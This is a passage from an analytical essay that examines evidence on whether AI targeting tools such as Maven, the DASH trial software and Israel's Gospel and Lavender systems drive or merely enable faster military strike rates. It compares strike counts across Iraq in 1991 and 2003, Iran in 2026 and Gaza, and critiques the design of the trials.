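Fyfe, as quoted by Artificial Bureaucracy, saw a clear difference between American and British leaders. The Americans pressed ahead at full speed. The British had more restrictive rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may attack, and methodically reconsidered the risks and benefits before approving a strike. Fyfe wrote that their "more reserved, conservative personalities" had "a very positive dampening effect" on a pace that was sometimes harried and chaotic. Many times, the British officer in charge kept the operation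 from moving too fast. The British-led shifts had no friendly fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage.

Baker takes this to show that mistakes were caught because of the delay. That may be right, but the shifts also differed in other ways. The British leaders were slower, but they also had stricter rules, and strict rules prevent some errors by excluding the riskiest targets, however quickly the officer decides. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) reported that Britain had its own approval process for targets involving British aircraft or bases, with delegated authority for time-sensitive ones. The missions may have differed too. A shift that mostly hit tanks in open desert would have had fewer chances to harm civilians than one supporting troops in a city.

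The comparison, as Baker reports it, also leaves out the number of strikes on each side, and without that nobody can turn "no incidents" into an error rate. If one strike in 200 causes a serious error, whoever is in charge, a shift leader who approved 100 strikes would have about a 61 percent chance of a clean record. The comparison also doesn't count the targets that escaped while British officers reconsidered, which is what worried Deptula.

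Fyfe's evidence is better on what sets the pace than on what prevents errors. Officers with the same kind of support ran one operations centre at different speeds. This resembles the case in the counterfactual test where the tool stays the same and the orders change, and the result favours the enabler account. But the evidence is one participant's observation of a short campaign that used the tools of 2003.

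Some of the pressure for speed came from the aircrews. Fyfe described a long-standing belief among fighter crews, and to some extent bomber crews, that returning with no bombs left was a sign of success. Some crews "went shopping for missions" so they could drop their weapons before going home. A simple measure of output rewarded more strikes, whatever their value, as reportedly happened with Israeli targeting staff.

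### What was left for AI to speed up

The US military sought speed long before it had AI decision support. Carnegie Endowment (2025) places automated targeting at the end of decades of theorising about "information dominance", the idea that the side with better information wins. Because the military gained much of that speed without modern AI, a fast campaign today is weak evidence that AI caused the speed.

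The wars from Vietnam to Iraq don't show that AI adds nothing. They differed in enemy, terrain and weapons as well as in technology, so we can't infer from them how fast the same campaign would have gone with AI. The best figures also measure latency for a limited set of urgent targets and provide little evidence about throughput. The speed of 2003 also required a large staff, with roughly 2,000 people working on targeting for the invasion, according to Artificial Bureaucracy.

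In an Air University thesis on sending current information directly to cockpits, Chapman concluded that the process still depended on labour-intensive work, which limited how much decision cycles could shrink. Software that took over this work could remove that limit, which better radios and armed drones had left in place.

Drones then made the problem worse. By 2010 the US Air Force was worried about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", as CNA recounts. A single Predator mission could generate hundreds of hours of video. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven after the Pentagon created it in 2017, said that thousands of analysts were spending 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks, and that adding more people would not solve the problem. Drones had met a demand for speed by shortening the wait between finding a target and striking it, but in doing so they had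 produced more video than people could watch. The Pentagon then turned to AI to clear the backlog, which fits the feedback account.

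## Exercises and trials that timed staffs using AI

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested Project Maven's software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in late 2020. Soldiers and developers practised the kill chain together, first in simple simulations and finally with live rounds against practice targets. The developers worked in 90-day cycles so soldiers could try each new version in an exercise.

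Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports timings from the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill. In the first exercise, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open on a base in North Carolina. The system then sent the tank's location to a Marine missile unit, which struck it. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in that exercise and, Cogbill said, less than one minute by 2024.

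Both timings involve AI, though, because an algorithm was already looking for the tank in 2020. The 2020 timing was of a first attempt, and the later one was of a system that soldiers and engineers had been improving for almost four years. Better algorithms may explain some of the gain, but slow detection alone is unlikely to explain a delay of more than 12 hours. Much of that delay probably came from the difficulty of connecting an Army screen to a Marine launcher.

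### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco reports the best-known result from Scarlet Dragon, which is that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 people.

Probasco doesn't say how anyone judged the match or give a source for it. "Performance" could mean targets per hour, minutes per target, accuracy or an experienced officer's overall impression. The study set out to explain how the Army managed to develop the software, and Probasco considered details of its use unsuitable for publication. Her evidence came from interviews, a visit to one development exercise in June 2023 and system data that the corps itself supplied. She may well have seen supporting figures, but readers can't check them.

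The two head counts may also cover different people. The figure of 20 covers the corps' cell, while the 2003 figure, as worded, could include analysts elsewhere who supported the cell. Probasco's team also saw company engineers working beside the soldiers during the exercises, and it isn't clear whether the 20 includes them.

Even if the head counts were exact, the 2003 staff would be a historical baseline, not a control group. It was fighting a war against people who hid and moved, while the corps was running an exercise it had designed. Satellites and networks had also improved in the twenty years between the two. A control group would have been a second staff with similar training, working through the same exercise with the older tools.

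Later accounts state the claim more firmly than the original. Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload" as the 2003 cell. In a 2026 study for CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that a team of 20 had done what once required 2,000, and cited only Probasco's earlier paper. This looks a little like the circular reporting that Lindsay found behind the Belgrade embassy strike, in which several documents were based on a single unsourced sentence.

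### A thousand decisions an hour

The Army's goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour allows a unit 3.6 seconds per decision. If 20 people share the decisions equally, each person has 72 seconds per decision. If two of them must look at every case, each person has 36 seconds per case.

These averages may overstate the time pressure, because the goal includes decisions to dismiss a target. If 900 of the 1,000 cases are obvious dismissals that take one person ten seconds each, they use 2.5 of the cell's 20 working hours. That leaves 17.5 hours for the other 100 cases, or ten and a half minutes per case. But if a single officer has to approve all 100 within the hour, they have 36 seconds for each.

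The amount of deliberation therefore depends on the mix of cases and on how many people can approve a strike. A commander could reach 1,000 decisions an hour by giving the staff many cases that are easy to dismiss, or by rushing the hard ones.

### Tenfold, then fivefold

The tenfold and fivefold estimates for computer vision and language models came from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CSIS took them from a book on Project Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

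Manson has since given figures that suggest the fivefold gain is in throughput. According to GZERO Media (2026), she said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day with them. These figures describe the system's capacity, not a staff's actual performance. The software might take as long as before on each target but work on five times as many at once. Processing a target is also not the same as approving or striking it.

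Multiplying the two gains, which would make targeting 50 times as fast, works only if both apply to the same work. Suppose finding a target takes 60 minutes and writing it up takes 40. If computer vision makes the first step ten times as fast and a language model makes the second five times as fast, the total falls from 100 minutes to 14, so the staff would be about seven times as fast.

### The DASH experiments

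The US Air Force has come closer to a proper comparison, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At these two-week events in Las Vegas, companies write software for one type of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, then work through simulated problems. In May 2026 a larger event called MASH linked three types of decision. Air Force officials and participants reported these results:

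| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Time not given | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Errors similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon system to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Errors similar to people's, but not all options workable |
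| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a sequence of actions | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% workable for people, 97% for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match capabilities, plan actions | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in about the same time | Analysis still under way |

In DASH 1, battle managers first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Because the software always came second, practice may account for some of the sevenfold gain, but probably not all of it.

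The speed gain reported for DASH 2 depends heavily on which figures one uses. The times in the table, which come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, make the software 120 times as fast at producing a set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) instead compared options per minute and found a 400-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, put the gain at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In the same article, one battle manager recalled that the task took about 10 minutes without AI, not 16.

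The sixteenfold figure could include time people spent using the results, but the reports don't specify when timing stopped. If an officer spent one minute checking each of the ten options, the task would take just over ten minutes, and the gain over 16 minutes would fall from 120-fold to 1.6-fold.

Some checking was necessary. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general said that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer needs some expertise to notice a mistake like that. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* acknowledges that about 30 percent of one company's recommendations were invalid, but adds that a single fix would have reduced this to under 10 percent. That is a fair point about software written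 in two weeks, although the fix would still need to be tested.

Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes per problem. The software ranked its solutions, so the officer could review just the first few, but then the ranking largely determines which alternatives the officer considers.

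DASH 3, in which British and Canadian operators took part alongside Americans, produced the most impressive figures for plan quality. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund listed several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the human planners under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the systems and data they normally use.

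The company whose tool scored 97 percent had also reformatted all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand, so the time of under a minute leaves out much human work. The 97 percent is also the best tool's score, compared with a typical human score. Even if all seven tools were equally good, the luckiest would look better than it is. A fairer comparison would use the average tool, or test the best one again on new problems.

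The drop in time from 19 minutes to one is far too large for most of these problems to explain, and the officials who reported it were fairly open about its limits. The quality comparison is much weaker. It supports the claim that a well-prepared tool can beat stressed people on unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show how the tool would compare with an experienced staff doing its usual work.

### Stricter designs from the early 2000s

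Two older US research programmes used better controls, although their software relied on expert rules and game theory rather than learning from data. The first, CADET, expanded a commander's sketch of an attack into a timetable of up to 500 detailed actions. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a test with five scenarios, in which nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans from CADET and from human staffs without knowing which were which. The researchers redrew some of the computer's plans to look human-made, and some human plans to look computer-made, in case the judges disliked one style.

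CADET scored an average of 4.2 out of 10 and the human staffs 4.4. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) reports that a person using CADET spent about 0.4 hours on each plan, compared with 16 person-hours for a human staff, about 40 times as much. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) indicates that the human figure comes from experienced observers' estimates of how long such work usually takes, so the two times were not measured in the same way.

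The test was also too small to establish equal quality. Nine judges each reviewed four plans, for a total of 36 reviews, or about 18 per side. The grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so the difference between the averages had a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points either way. CADET's plans could have been a point worse than the human staffs' plans without the test detecting it.

Kott and colleagues also noticed that officers had trouble understanding CADET's timetables, even in a familiar layout. They suggested that such a chart may work well as shorthand for one's own thinking but poorly for presenting someone else's. If so, a staff that gets its plan in 20 seconds may need some of the hours it saved to work out why the plan looks as it does.

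The second programme, RAID, predicted what enemy fighters in a city would do next. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports 18 pairs of simulated battles. In each pair, the same commander fought once with support from RAID and once with support from four human experts. The researchers left several days between the two games and varied their order, which guards against the practice effect seen in DASH 1. Five experienced players controlled the enemy and could not tell whether the commander was supported by RAID or the experts.

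The commander did better with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. Chance alone would produce at least 11 wins about 24 percent of the time, so the count by itself is weak evidence that RAID was superior. Ownby and Kott claim only that it was at least as effective as the experts, based on average scores as well as wins. Both sides had complete and accurate information about each other's forces, which never happens in war. The organisers also paused the battle every 15 minutes to give the commander new predictions. The experiment therefore tested whether software could give advice as good as a staff's, but not what happens when the enemy keeps moving while the commander thinks.

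RAID at least tested its plans against human opponents, which is more demanding than rating them on paper. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns that planning metrics leave out factors such as morale and the enemy's reaction. The same doubt applies to the 97 percent figure in DASH 3.

### How much of the gain comes from integration

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that before Maven, people moved detections by hand between "eight or nine systems". According to CSIS, analysts sometimes also had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. Putting everything in one system would save time even without AI.

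An invented example shows how easy it is to wrongly credit AI with all the time saved. The figures are minutes from when an image arrives to when the target file is finished.

| | Separate systems | One system |
|---|---|---|
| People search the images | 100 | 60 |
| An algorithm searches the images | 70 | 30 |

The time falls from 100 minutes to 30, and 40 of the 70 minutes saved come from integration. Someone who compared only the times before and after might attribute all 70 to AI. To separate the two effects, a trial needs to include the top right cell, in which people search the images themselves but use the single system for everything else.

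The XVIII Airborne Corps was in a good position to run that trial. Probasco reports that soldiers turned off algorithms when they noticed them becoming less accurate. Comparing the cell's times on those occasions with its times for similar work with the algorithms on would have given a rough estimate of how much the AI itself affected the cell's speed.

The two effects can't be fully separated, because AI tools need data they can read. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude in their CSET study that access to data, not software development, is the main obstacle to wider use. Much of the data these tools need sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. A military might never clean it up without the prospect of using AI, in which case the integration would be partly due to AI. Even so, if a government banned the algorithm in the example and kept the single system, the staff would still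 be much faster than before.

### Urgent orders and single tasks

These trials are good evidence that software saves time on single tasks. DASH comes fairly close to meeting the counterfactual test for a cause, since people needed much longer to do similar work without the software. That supports part of the driver account.

DASH 3 doesn't distinguish between the driver and enabler accounts, because the organisers told everyone to hurry and both accounts predict the same result under urgent orders. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the instructions were "Formulate your plan, give me your plan, go go go."

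A more informative trial would give similar teams the same problems and let them take as long as they thought they needed. If the teams with AI still finished in a minute, the tool would be changing their pace without an order, but if they used the other 18 minutes to check the plan, it would only be giving them the option to go faster. The Air Force already collects some relevant data. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers measured workload at a 2026 event, and that their lead, Elizabeth Frost, believes well-designed tools can free up mental capacity. People with a lower workload could do more checking or handle more targets, so the researchers would need to record how they used the freed capacity.

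DASH also fits the demand account. The Air Force decided which decisions it wanted to speed up, invited companies to write the software, and plans to turn the findings into requirements for future purchases. Scarlet Dragon began slightly differently. According to Cogbill, General Kurilla told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", which suggests he wanted AI for its own sake as well as for speed.

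The trials provide much less evidence about whole campaigns. The gain in speed seems to shrink as the timed task grows, as expected when some steps remain unautomated. In DASH 2, the software was 120 times as fast at a single step. In MASH, where three tools worked in sequence, a captain estimated in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the team could do five or six tasks in the time one had taken. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and the MASH figure is one participant's impression. MASH also depended on integration software that let the three companies' tools exchange data.

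Even MASH stopped well short of a strike. Ohlund explained that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and instead prepares options for a general. The reported gain excludes the time the general takes to choose and the time it takes to load an aircraft and fly it to the target.

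## The 2026 air campaign against Iran: what explains the strike rate

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest test so far of the driver account. It began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Unlike the DASH trials, it produced counts of actual strikes. But there was no identical campaign without AI tools, so the nearest comparisons are the opening days of earlier American air wars and the later weeks of this one.

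### Thirty-eight days of counts

Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, published running totals of targets struck. The total was 1,700 after 72 hours, according to *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced more than 2,000 on 4 March, about 103 hours into the campaign, and more than 5,000 on 10 March, according to the transcript in Small Wars Journal's *Secretary of War and CJCS, Air Force Gen. Dan Caine* (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at about 6,000 on 12 March. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 by 28 March and more than 13,000 in its 6 April fact sheet. Dividing the increase between two totals by the number of days between them gives a rough daily rate.

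| Period | Targets added | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours 24 to 72 | 700 | 350 |
| Hours 72 to 103 | 300 | 230 |
| 4 to 10 March | 3,000 | 500 |
| 12 to 28 March | 5,000 | 310 |
| 28 March to 6 April | 2,000 | 220 |

Officials mostly gave rounded minimums, so the last rate could be anywhere from about 110 to 330. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the White House's figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which works out to about 340 a day. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

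These are all American figures. In a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine said Israel had separately struck hundreds of targets in the first two days. Some accounts don't clearly separate the two campaigns. *90 Second War*, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, gives 15,000 targets by day 13, when CENTCOM's count was about 6,000. The larger figure may include Israeli attacks or count something other than targets.

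A target is also different from a strike, which is one attack, and from a munition, which is one bomb or missile. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* explains that the American count covers whole installations as well as single launchers and radars. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 3 March that his forces had hit nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions, or roughly one per target, according to Israel National News. A day earlier, Caine spoke of "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance, which would be ten or more per target. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing, and Caine may have been including cannon rounds or other small items.

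### The case for AI

The best-known case for AI is Cooper's remark in an 11 March video about AI turning hours and even days into seconds. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he also says that AI systems sift vast amounts of data so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. He adds that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

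Others describe similar gains. The commander of US Air Force special operations said AI tools now spread the analysis of drone video across the intelligence community in seconds, which could otherwise take hours, according to Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026). The Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend, quoted by the Financial Times and cited in Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*, said language models let militaries identify a much larger pool of targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, makes the strongest claim, calling the opening tempo "unachievable by humans alone" and saying the United States has not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history.

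Cooper was in a position to know, but he didn't name the processes whose speed he described or the systems they used. Speeding up one step also doesn't necessarily raise the strike rate. Pigman reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war.

CSIS made the boldest numerical claim, a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gave no baseline. Taken literally, it implies that older methods could handle only about 100 targets a day.

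### The opening days of 1991 and 2003

The main air attack on Iraq in 2003 began on the evening of 21 March. General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that forces would hit "several hundred military targets" in the coming hours. *Gulf War II* (Air Force Association, 2003), which quotes him, counts more than 700 strike sorties and more than 500 cruise missile attacks. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (U.S. Air Force, 2003) puts the number of strike sorties closer to 1,000.

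Myers was making a forecast, but Cooper's comparison is consistent with it. Cooper described the opening in Iran as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he meant targets, the 2003 figure was a little over 500, about five times the ceiling the CSIS claim implies.

Even 500 may understate what was possible in 2003. In the nine months before the invasion, US commanders had used patrols over Iraq to drop 606 bombs on 391 targets. They also chose not to strike some targets on the opening night, partly because ground troops had already overrun the area. CSIS compares what the US military did in 2026 with what it could have done earlier, so the right baseline would include those targets too.

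The 1991 opening is harder to compare because the histories give no total number of targets. *Desert Storm* (Correll, Reynolds and colleagues, 2017) reports 2,775 sorties in the first 24 hours, and says the coalition attacked more targets that day than the US Eighth Air Force hit in Europe in 1942 and 1943. The coalition used fewer guided weapons, which made up less than a tenth of the munitions used in that war. These figures don't give a ratio, but a day on that scale very likely covered more than 100 targets.

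The comparison is less clear across whole campaigns. The official tally in Heinloo adds up to about 19,900 aim points struck in 30 days. An aim point is the exact spot where planners want a weapon to land, so a large building can have several. For 1991, the nearest equivalent is about 40,000 air-to-ground sorties, as reported in LegiStorm's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a summary of a government report.

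| | Iraq, 1991 | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 2,775 sorties | Several hundred targets | More than 1,000 targets |
| Whole period | 40,000 attack sorties in 43 days | 19,900 aim points in 30 days | 13,000 targets in 38 days |
| Average per day | 930 sorties | 660 aim points | 340 targets |

If Cooper's figure of about one munition per target is right, a "target" in Iran was often about the same as an aim point. In that case, the 2003 Iraq campaign had almost twice the daily rate of the 2026 campaign, and RUSI's claim of an unprecedented rate holds at most for the opening of the Iran campaign. But nearly 80 percent of the 2003 aim points were in attacks supporting ground troops or hunting Iraqi forces in assigned areas, and the United States sent no invading army into Iran. Excluding those attacks, the 2003 rate falls to about 140 aim points a day, and the 2026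 rate was 2.4 times as high.

The choice of unit can even reverse the result for a single day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* (2003) reports preparatory attacks on about 1,400 aim points on 19 March 2003, which is more than the number of targets on the first day in Iran. (That date fits poorly with the other accounts, so the figure may belong to the main attack two days later.)

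The tenfold claim could still be right about something narrower, such as output per person. The 2003 air operations centre had roughly 2,000 people. If a fifth as many ran the opening of the Iran campaign, twice the targets would mean ten times as many per person. Or CSIS may have meant fleeting targets. The 2003 tally lists 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other dynamic targets, which together come to 28 a day. Ten times that would be 280, close to the later daily rate in Iran, though crews in 2003 also found thousands of vehicles themselves while patrolling.

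### Target lists built over years

Caine said the opening strikes followed months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against "this particular target set". Defense One lists headquarters, air defence systems, missile sites and ships among the first day's targets. Many of these were at known locations.

AI is less useful for known, fixed targets. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article that draws on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, Albergotti (2026) reports that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites typically come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

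The target files behind the figure of 1,000 in a day could have been prepared in advance without AI. A staff that finished three files a day would have more than 1,000 after a year. Rechecking them before the war need not have caused a long delay either. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 files would take 500 hours of work, which 21 people could finish in two 12-hour shifts each.

The Cove calculates that the opening tempo left less than 48 seconds for human review of each target. The figure matches 900 strikes spread over 12 hours. But the calculation assumes that a single reviewer checked the targets one at a time and started only when the bombing did. If people had examined most of the files beforehand, the figure is the average interval between strikes and does not measure how long the reviews took. Those earlier reviews could still have been poor, as the school strike at Minab suggests, but the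 pace on 28 February would not be the reason.

Planning the strikes is a separate job from choosing the targets, and there was time for that too. The United States spent about 30 days moving forces into the region before the war. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that planning used to take 50 people two weeks. Even at that pace, planners could have prepared the first day's strikes by hand during the buildup.

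AI may have helped before the war, since Central Command was already using Maven in 2024 and its analysts could have used it to find sites and update files. If so, it made the target list longer or more current by February 2026, and measurements of speed that start on the first day of the war would not include that earlier work.

### Aircraft, weapons and air defences

The build-up brought two aircraft carriers, bombers, dozens of refueling tankers and, by Cooper's count, 200 fighters. US forces also fired ship-launched cruise missiles, Army missiles and one-way attack drones. Without these aircraft and weapons, a longer target list would not have let US forces strike more targets on the first day.

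However, the number of aircraft can't explain why the opening of the Iran campaign was larger than the one in 2003, when the coalition had about 735 fighters. The 2026 force hit more targets with far fewer fighters, which is the best point in favour of AI in this comparison. Missiles and drones may account for part of the difference, and the 2003 force was also preparing to support an invasion. Still, better targeting software could be one reason the smaller force was more productive.

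Over the longer run, the number of targets struck per flight looks much the same as in 2003. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reports 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights in the first month, or about 0.95 targets per flight. In 2003, fighters and bombers flew about 20,700 sorties and struck 0.96 aim points per sortie. The match may be partly a coincidence, because CENTCOM's "combat flights" may include aircraft that carried no bombs, and missiles from ships hit some of the targets. But if slow target selection had held back earlier air forces, AI should have increased the number of targets per flight.

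The change in pace after the first few days coincided with changes in weapons and air defences. On 4 March, Caine said that Central Command was moving from long-range missiles to bombs dropped from directly over Iran. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said the stockpile of such bombs was "nearly unlimited", according to the transcript in Iran Watch. More bombers and fighters were arriving that day. Over the next six days, the rate rose from about 230 targets a day to 500.

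The switch was possible because Iran could no longer defend much of its airspace. US cyber and space units had begun the war by disrupting Iranian communications and sensors, and Caine announced local air superiority after 57 hours. By 10 March he said that most of Iran's better anti-aircraft missiles were no longer a factor. *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* (Lopez, 2026) reports that B-52s, which are large, old bombers that are easy to see on radar, were flying over Iran by the end of the month.

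The explanations based on AI and on aircraft numbers partly overlap. Air Force Times reported that another tool sent information to cockpits within two or three seconds, and that the special operations commander credited it with saving many aircraft. A force that loses fewer aircraft can fly more missions, so AI could have raised the strike rate without speeding up any targeting decision.

### Orders and rules

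President Donald Trump's order to begin ended with "No aborts. Good luck." Caine said that the enemy was meant to see "speed, surprise and violence of action". A campaign with those aims concentrates strikes on the first day, because the enemy can be surprised only once and will have moved whatever it can by the second day. The coalition had similar aims in 1991, when it attacked every category of target on the first night instead of working through them in stages.

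The government kept control of the pace afterwards. On 10 March Hegseth promised the most intense day of strikes so far and said the president "gets to control the throttle". His statement is close to the enabler account, but it does not show how high the rate could have gone without AI.

Lopez also quotes Hegseth as saying that troops throughout the region told him they wanted "everything faster". This is some evidence of a demand for speed, although troops rarely tell a visiting official who praises speed that they want less of it. The comments also date from a month into the war, too late to explain why the Pentagon bought the software.

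Hegseth boasted that there were "no stupid rules of engagement" and that commanders had "maximum authorities". Looser rules can raise the strike rate by making more things valid targets and by shortening approval. RUSI adds that the government had gutted the offices responsible for limiting civilian harm.

The 2003 record gives some idea of how much a strict rule reduces the number of strikes. Air commanders then needed personal approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill 30 or more civilians. They asked more than 50 times, and he agreed every time. Even if he had refused them all, the total of 19,900 aim points would have changed very little. The indirect effect may have been larger, because planners could drop or redesign a strike to stay below the limit. The air commander also told pilots to bring their bombs back if they could not identify the target,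 and many did. Hegseth didn't say which rules had changed in 2026, so the effect of the changes can't be quantified.

### After the first day

The strike rate fell by about two-thirds on the second and third days. Maven was still running and the orders were still urgent, so neither can explain the fall. Such a fall would be expected if the first day used up a stock of prepared strikes and long-range missiles. The rate then doubled in the second week and dropped again, which suggests that causes other than the software could change it by a factor of two or more.

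None of this rules out the driver account, because the rate might have fallen much further without AI. The later weeks are a better test of that account than the first day, because by then US forces were searching for mobile missile launchers, the kind of target AI should help with most. Caine said on 4 March that much of the surveillance fleet was doing this. Singh reports that the missile expert Fabian Hoffmann thinks image recognition may have helped to find launchers in drone footage.

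It is hard to say where the later targets came from. On 11 March, the day of Cooper's video, Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". By then US forces had struck about 5,500 targets, and they went on to strike at least 7,500 more. Trump may have been speaking loosely, or AI may have kept finding new targets, as the driver account would predict. But the aims of the campaign were also widening. The day before, Caine had said that Central Command was starting to target Iran's arms industry, and the White House later counted 1,450 industrial targets. Factories were already on the map before the war and became targets when the campaign's aims were widened to include them.

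The enabler account fits this record somewhat better than the driver account, since the strike rate changed with weapons, access to Iranian airspace and the choice of targets. But the fit is loose, because several of these factors changed in the same week, and a shortage of worthwhile targets would also lower the rate late in the campaign, whatever the role of AI.

### Records that could separate the explanations

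The Pentagon could settle much of this with data that Maven probably already holds. The most useful data would show when someone opened and last checked each target file, and when the strike took place. If nearly all of the first 1,000 files were years old, AI had little to do with finding those targets. The case that AI explains the strike rate would be much stronger if half the targets struck in late March had files less than a day old.

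Staff hours per target would show whether the software saved labour and how commanders used the time saved. If the time per target fell from ten hours to one and the number of targets stayed level, the staff either shrank or spent the time on something else. If the number of targets instead rose tenfold under the same orders, rules and supply of aircraft, that would be close to direct evidence for the driver account. Staff would need to record hours spent checking targets separately from clerical work, or the figures would not show whether deliberation had changed.

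Separate strike rates for fixed and moving targets would also help show whether AI explains the pace, but the White House's published categories, such as air defence and industry, don't distinguish between the two. If AI was responsible, the gain over 2003 should be largest for mobile launchers and smallest for buildings. A similar gain for both would suggest that weapons, aircraft or orders were responsible instead.

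The last item is whether a shortage of targets or of aircraft limited the strike rate. Faster targeting could have raised the rate on a given day if armed aircraft were circling until the staff sent them a target, but not if approved targets were already in a queue until an aircraft was free.

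## Gaza and Ukraine: policy choices, target supply and time

In its earlier wars in Gaza, Israel had plenty of aircraft nearby but too few targets for them. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* notes that the air force would hit every target it knew of within a few weeks. In 2019 the military created a directorate to build a bank of targets before the next war. The shortage of targets makes Gaza a better place to look for an effect of faster targeting than the opening day in Iran.

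The wish for more targets predated the 2023 war. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) quotes a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, which called people a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. The commander, Yossi Sariel, imagined 80,000 targets prepared before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it, according to Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*. This is some of the most direct evidence for the demand account.

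### What the Gospel and Lavender reportedly do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. It searches intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. A former military leader told the Post that image recognition cut the search for buried launchers and new tunnels from a week to 30 minutes.

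According to +972's sources, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks it probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model finds traits shared by people the military already suspects, then searches for those traits in everyone else. Nobody has labelled the rest as civilians, so the model has no confirmed examples of non-militants. Sariel's book suggests traits such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones or addresses, which people also do when they flee bombing.

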